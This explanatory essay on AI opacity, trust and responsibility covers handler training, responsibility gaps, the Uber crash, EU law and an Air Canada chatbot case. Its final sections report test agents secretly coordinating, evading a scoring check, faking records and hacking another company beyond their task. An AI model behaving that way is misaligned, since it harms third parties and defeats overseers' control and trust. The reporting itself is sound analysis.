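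This is a good reply to anyone who thinks opacity alone rules out trust. It doesn't show that a record is enough, because people don't trust a surgeon on her record alone. They also know that she passed examinations, trained under supervision and will probably make the kinds of mistake that other surgeons make. Chater acknowledges that people have similar minds and life experiences, which makes it safer to infer what someone else is thinking. People have much less basis for predicting how a language model will behave in a new situation.

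Differences in scale can also justify different standards. A biased loan officer affects the applicants who come to her desk, and a colleague might decide the same cases differently. If a bank uses one model in every branch, all its applicants face the same bias.

Machines are easier to test as well. A developer can return a model to the same state thousands of times and show it the same case with only the defendant's race changed, which no one can do with a judge. Shen makes a similar point about repeating a run exactly. It seems reasonable to ask for more evidence about a system when it is easy to collect, and this doesn't require anyone to read the system's internals.

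### Training people as handlers

Wood proposes that people working with opaque systems in war or medicine should become their "handlers", like the soldiers who work with military dogs. A dog's mind is also opaque, and the dog may disobey. Its handler learns through long experience when it is likely to go wrong, and has to decide when it is safe to let the dog off the leash. Wood thinks familiarity matters more than transparency here. He compares handlers with pilots and tank commanders, who can often sense that something is wrong with a machine before they can say what it is.

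Handlers would work with a system from its training onwards. They would learn what data it was trained on, watch the mistakes it made and see how engineers corrected them. They would also try to trick or break it to learn its limits first-hand. Once the army deployed it, handlers would judge whether it was safe and lawful to use in each situation and answer for the result. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong and have some say in any retraining.

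This would produce a different kind of evidence from a random sample of clean runs. Attempts to break a system are not typical of its future uses, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply to them and we can't use them to estimate how often the system will fail. They can still reveal where it fails, which someone needs to know when conditions change. A handler who had seen a system mistake farm vehicles for tanks in training would know to keep it away from farmland, however good its overall record was.

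Wood recognises several limits to the comparison with dogs. One AI system may control many weapons at once, so a single fault can spread much further than one dog's mistake. Its errors may come from corrupted data or electronic interference, which a handler can't spot by looking for signs of fear. Handlers may also become too attached to a machine. Wood mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot, although armies use such robots partly to keep soldiers out of danger.

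The proposal relies heavily on trained intuition, and Wood doesn't test whether handlers would predict a system's failures better than other users. He concedes that familiarity with an animal doesn't always make its owner good at predicting what it will do, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. Intuition needs frequent and clear feedback, which a handler won't get if the system fails once in 10,000 uses or if nobody finds out about its mistakes. An update to the system could also make much of a handler's experience out of date. To test handlers' predictions fairly, researchers would give handlers and ordinary operators the same unfamiliar situations, ask them when they would stop the system, and compare their answers with what it then did.

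## Who is held responsible for what an opaque system does

Wood argues that handlers would make it easier to trace responsibility when an opaque system does harm, because a trained person would have decided to use it. But a careful handler could still release a system that does something nobody expected. It may be unfair to blame her for that, and just as unfair to blame the people who built the system.

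### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines will cause some harms for which nobody can fairly take the blame. The argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. The maker and the operator of a machine are therefore to blame for what it does only as far as they can predict and control it.
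3. A machine that goes on learning in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither of them can fully predict or control it.
4. Such a machine will sometimes do harm that neither of them could have foreseen or prevented.
5. It would be unjust to blame either of them for that harm, and there is nobody else to blame.

If a man burns down his house with a candle, people ordinarily hold him responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, they hold the manufacturer responsible. Sometimes nobody has enough control to be held responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost.

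Matthias thinks learning machines will make such cases common. For example, the lifts in a 90-floor office tower can use reinforcement learning to keep waiting times short, but they have to keep experimenting as the traffic changes, and some of what they try will be wrong. If they leave an executive waiting for half an hour and she misses an important meeting, the manufacturer can reply that the lifts have changed their own settings since it sold them. In another of his examples, a robot dog learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child.

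The manufacturer knew that the lifts would sometimes make mistakes, even if it couldn't predict this one. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge because a statistic is no guarantee against error. But people often blame someone for taking a known risk, such as speeding past a school, even if that person didn't know exactly what harm would follow. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He also thinks there may be no safer alternative, since simpler machines can't do jobs such as controlling traffic or exploring planets.

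The argument is weaker for systems that stop learning before anyone uses them. If the bank's loan model has fixed parameters, the bank can test the same model it will use. Nobody can predict every score, but the bank has more control than the owner of the lifts.

### Whether the gap is real

People who release an unpredictable machine can at least know that it is unpredictable and choose not to release it. They are to blame for the results if releasing it was reckless, but if the decision was reasonable, any harm was an accident.

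*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a version of this reply that Simpson and Müller published in 2016. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable care, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for learning machines, provided that the technology reduces the total risk and keeps the risk to each person as low as possible.

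The second condition matters when a technology moves risk from one group to another. Suppose automated cars would cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 40 but raise cyclist deaths from 5 to 15. Cyclists could reasonably object if the makers could have prevented those deaths.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some harms without a culprit are acceptable, but object that the reply assumes people already know what reasonable care is. Engineers have standards for bridges, but lawyers are still debating whether anyone can set similar standards for AI. This is a serious practical problem, but it is less fundamental than Matthias's, because once a regulator requires makers to test for a known kind of failure, it is fair to blame those who don't.

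Other philosophers think the concept is at fault. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) concludes that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility, not in the technology. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept in two, one part for problems of knowledge and one for problems of control.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci keep the concept but distinguish four gaps. The examples here adapt theirs to lending and public benefits:

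| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame | A model wrongly refuses thousands of people because of a fault that nobody could have foreseen |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain her own part in a decision | A loan officer can't tell an applicant why she refused him |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decisions to citizens | A welfare office relies on a contractor that won't disclose how its software works |
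| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job | Engineers care only about the model's accuracy |

A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. A good explanation method could help the loan officer, but it wouldn't make the contractor disclose anything or give the engineers a wider sense of duty. Making the bank compensate the people it refused would help them without explaining the refusals. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large organisations had these problems before AI. When many people each contribute a little to a bad result, it can be hard to blame any one of them.

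*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) rejects the idea that makers can plead ignorance. Someone who deploys a system must have had some reason to think it was good enough for the job, and outsiders can examine that reason even if nobody can follow the computation. For example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed people tend to repay their loans. Proper testing should reveal this, and the bank should then reject the model, because dressing well doesn't make anyone creditworthy. If the bank never checked, it chose to remain ignorant. Kroll calls the use of inadequate technology "malpractice" and compares it with medicine, where doctors can't foresee every outcome but still have to meet a standard of care.

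This is a convincing reply to a bank that didn't test its model. It is less useful when a company tested its system well but missed a rare failure, which even thousands of clean runs can't rule out. A general-purpose language model is also harder to show fit for its purpose, because its users decide what to do with it. Some harms for which no one is responsible will therefore remain, but probably far fewer than Matthias feared.

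### The moral crumple zone

When it is unclear who is to blame, people may blame the wrong person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite John Danaher's warning that responsibility gaps can feed a desire for scapegoats. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes who the scapegoat is likely to be. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot switched off when the speed sensors iced over, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take control.

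On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was there to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone.

The car's data revealed other failures. Its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, for example from a vehicle to a bicycle. Each time, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

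The safety board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

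Vasquez was partly to blame, since she could have put her phone away. But Uber had asked her to keep watching a machine that nearly always works, which people do badly. She was also the only person to face criminal charges, although others had made the decisions about the software, the brakes and the crew. A loan officer could similarly be held responsible for decisions she hardly controls if her bank requires her to approve every score but gives her only two minutes and no reasons for the score.

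### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that people don't always put most of the blame on the nearest human. In three studies published in 2024, Minjoo Joo found that people blamed an AI system more for a moral wrong when they saw it as having a humanlike mind. This gives some support to Gyevnar and colleagues' concern that a company could describe its AI system in mental terms to play down its own part in an accident.

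In 2023, Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha asked 1,153 people, over three studies, how much they blamed AI systems, their designers and their users for harm. Whether the system was explainable made no difference to how much people blamed any of the three. People blamed designers and users more when they thought the system was unfair or harmful, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system itself. Blame for the system depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. In two earlier experiments on bail decisions, the same researchers found that people blamed AI systems and humans about equally for the same task.

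The study that most closely matches the Tempe crash was published in 2020 by Edmond Awad and colleagues. Participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient with faulty automated cars, and that governments may need to set the safety standards themselves.

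All these studies used short written cases, so they show people's first reactions, not what a jury would decide after weeks of evidence. Blaming the machine less matters only if it helps the company that made it, since a machine can't pay damages or go to prison.

### Rights to an explanation

Courts have to decide cases without waiting for an answer to Matthias, and usually without anyone reading a system's parameters. European law deals with this partly by giving people a right to an explanation, as in the Austrian case about a mobile phone contract (C-203/22). That right comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and covers fully automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an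 employee formally approve the outcome.

A court can check a lender's explanation against the model's behaviour, for example by having an expert test a counterfactual explanation. But even a faithful explanation doesn't establish that the lender did anything wrong.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when they are seriously affected by a decision based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The organisation that made the decision must explain its main elements and what part the system played, even if a person made the final choice. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one.

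Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses. The postponement would include the rule that defines high-risk systems, but not Article 86 itself. Without that rule, it is unclear which decisions Article 86 would apply to.

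Kroll is sceptical about individual rights of this kind, because they don't reveal how a system treats groups. An applicant might receive an accurate explanation without learning that the bank refuses people from her district twice as often as people from other districts.

### Liability without reading the system

A person who has suffered harm may care more about compensation than about an explanation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

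A product is defective if it is less safe than people can reasonably expect or than the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the effects of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The maker of Matthias's robot dog therefore couldn't escape liability just by showing that the dog had taught itself to gallop.

Proving a defect in an opaque system could still be very difficult, so the directive helps claimants in two ways. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can require the company to disclose what it has, with protection for trade secrets. Courts must also presume certain facts, unless the company proves otherwise:

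| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
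| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Behaviour alone may show an obvious malfunction, as when a robot lawnmower drives through a fence. It is less useful when a good system would sometimes make the same mistake. If a diagnostic program misses a tumour, the patient may need evidence that it misses more tumours than people are entitled to expect, and one case can't show that.

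The directive also leaves part of the gap open. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not a wrongly refused loan. The Commission had proposed a separate law to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

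A small Canadian case shows how little a tribunal may need to know about a system. In 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused Moffatt's claim because its policy, on another page of the same website, didn't allow claims after travel.

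In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took one of the airline's arguments to be that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal didn't need it. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, so the tribunal could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy.

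### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The case raises three questions that people easily confuse: what caused the agents to attack, what they were trying to achieve, and which people, if any, were at fault.

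METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is mostly about the agents' motives. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack.

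METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. An early report, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, instead described the goal as stealing the solutions to the test. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake. They had also worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them. But they expected the scoring program to reject any answer they had obtained in a forbidden way. Before the attack, most of their messages were about getting around this check, and the attack grew out of that work.

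OpenAI's version of the test didn't actually include the check. If METR is right, the agents attacked because of a false belief, in the sense in which people ascribe beliefs to machines. An agent that knew there was no check would then be expected to submit its answer without attacking Hugging Face. Testing this counterfactual would be useful, but METR couldn't do so because OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident.

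METR's conclusion therefore depends on the records, which have several weaknesses:

- They were slightly incomplete, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked in small experiments.
- There was too much material to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack.
- METR noticed that the analysing agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it couldn't rule out that they had lied.

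The agents' written reasoning could also have left out something that influenced them, as written reasoning often does in hint tests. But their messages and actions support the same account of their motive, so that account is more credible than if it depended on the reasoning alone.

Wanting to pass the test doesn't explain why these agents would attack another company to do it, when they often recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. The impossible tasks probably contributed by driving agents to look for ways to cheat. One researcher suggested that training had taught the agents to cooperate with each other, but METR's investigation didn't cover training.

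Finding the cause would require changing these conditions one at a time and rerunning the agents. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to do this after serious incidents. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears, which would require far more than black-box access. Anthropic used simulations to try to reproduce incidents involving its own models, and examined the models' training for a root cause. In the simulations, the models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. Because this was true, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

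### What California alleges

Fault depends on what people knew, what they could control and what they owed to others, so the agents' behaviour can provide only part of the evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. By Matthias's first step, this ignorance seems to excuse OpenAI. But OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If its staff knew this before July, they had a warning, even if nobody could have predicted this attack. The agents' transcripts can't show when the staff found out.

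California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company removed safeguards during testing, ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safety. The state says OpenAI officials told it that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) also reports this figure.

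The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants a court order to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has faced this problem and that the suit singles it out. It cited its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards as evidence that it had responded openly.

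These allegations treat the decision to run the tests as the wrongful act, much like the reply that makers choose the risk. The agents' motive therefore matters less to the suit than to METR, since the attack would have harmed Hugging Face whether the agents wanted the answers or the scoring method. The safeguards matter more than the motive. METR confirms that OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that normally block dangerous computer-security requests, and thinks the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. Testers may need to see everything a model can do, so turning the filters off wasn't necessarily careless, but it made keeping the agents isolated more important.

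To prove its case, the state will need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and when. Smalley reports that the state has complained that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The obstacle here is secrecy, not the complexity of the models, and a court can order a company to hand over its records.
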